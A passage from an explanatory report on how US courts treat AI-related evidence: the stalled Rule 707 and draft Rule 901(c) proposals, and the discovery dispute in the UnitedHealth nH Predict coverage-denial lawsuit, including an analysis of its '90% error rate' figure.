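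In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology experts first. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, an advocacy group that takes part in debates about court rules, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

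The committee is also keeping a draft rule on fabricated evidence, 901(c), in reserve. Suppose the shop produces a chat containing "yes, refund me" and the customer says that generative AI made it up. Under the draft, she would first have to present evidence beyond her own accusation from which a reasonable person could find that the message was fabricated, such as an emailed transcript with different words. The shop would then have to show that its chat was more likely than not authentic, even if it had a certification under Rule 902. Furman reports that only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues, which is one reason the committee is waiting.

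### Reconstructing decisions in the UnitedHealth case

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth shows how people try to reconstruct automated decisions through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. The case involves nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It is not a language-model agent. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities.

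The patients and families who sued in 2023 allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. They want to represent a larger class of patients. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith, depend on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the companies' account, which differs from the patients' account in the complaint. It describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage but cannot deny it, and one of about 122 physicians individually reviews any case that may end in a denial.

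The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, left that question for later and decided only which evidence the companies must hand over.

| Must produce | Need not produce |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for claims at skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict |
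| Documents on how nH Predict works, its aims and its use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Documents on projected savings on care after hospital | General figures on the companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend this care | Discipline records for all naviHealth employees |

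The companies must also produce documents from the internal board that reviewed nH Predict. The records from 2017 onward cover the two years before naviHealth began working on these claims for UnitedHealth. The court reasoned that changes in policies, training or incentives after the tool was introduced could be circumstantial evidence of a breach.

Court-ordered document production is a slow way to find out who made a decision. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the companies had to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade, and got an extra 30 days to do so. UnitedHealth had offered a sample of patients' administrative records, along with data on the wider group's claims. A dated record of each prediction, each referral to a physician and each physician's decision could answer some questions more directly,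 such as whether a physician had opened the file before the denial.

A log entry reading "physician denied coverage" would not show whether the physician had exercised independent judgement or just accepted the prediction. Evidence about staff targets and discipline could help answer that question, but a log of the tool's actions would not contain it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal documents that set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. The court has made no finding about what effect such a target had.

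The best-known number in the case, the "90% error rate", isn't an error rate for the tool, even if the allegation behind it is true. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody had reviewed. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials may not be typical.

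The court's order also cites a Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court used the report to decide which documents were relevant, and didn't find that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong. The parties were still disputing the pleadings in August 2026, when the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) asked the court to stop the companies from adding a late defence.
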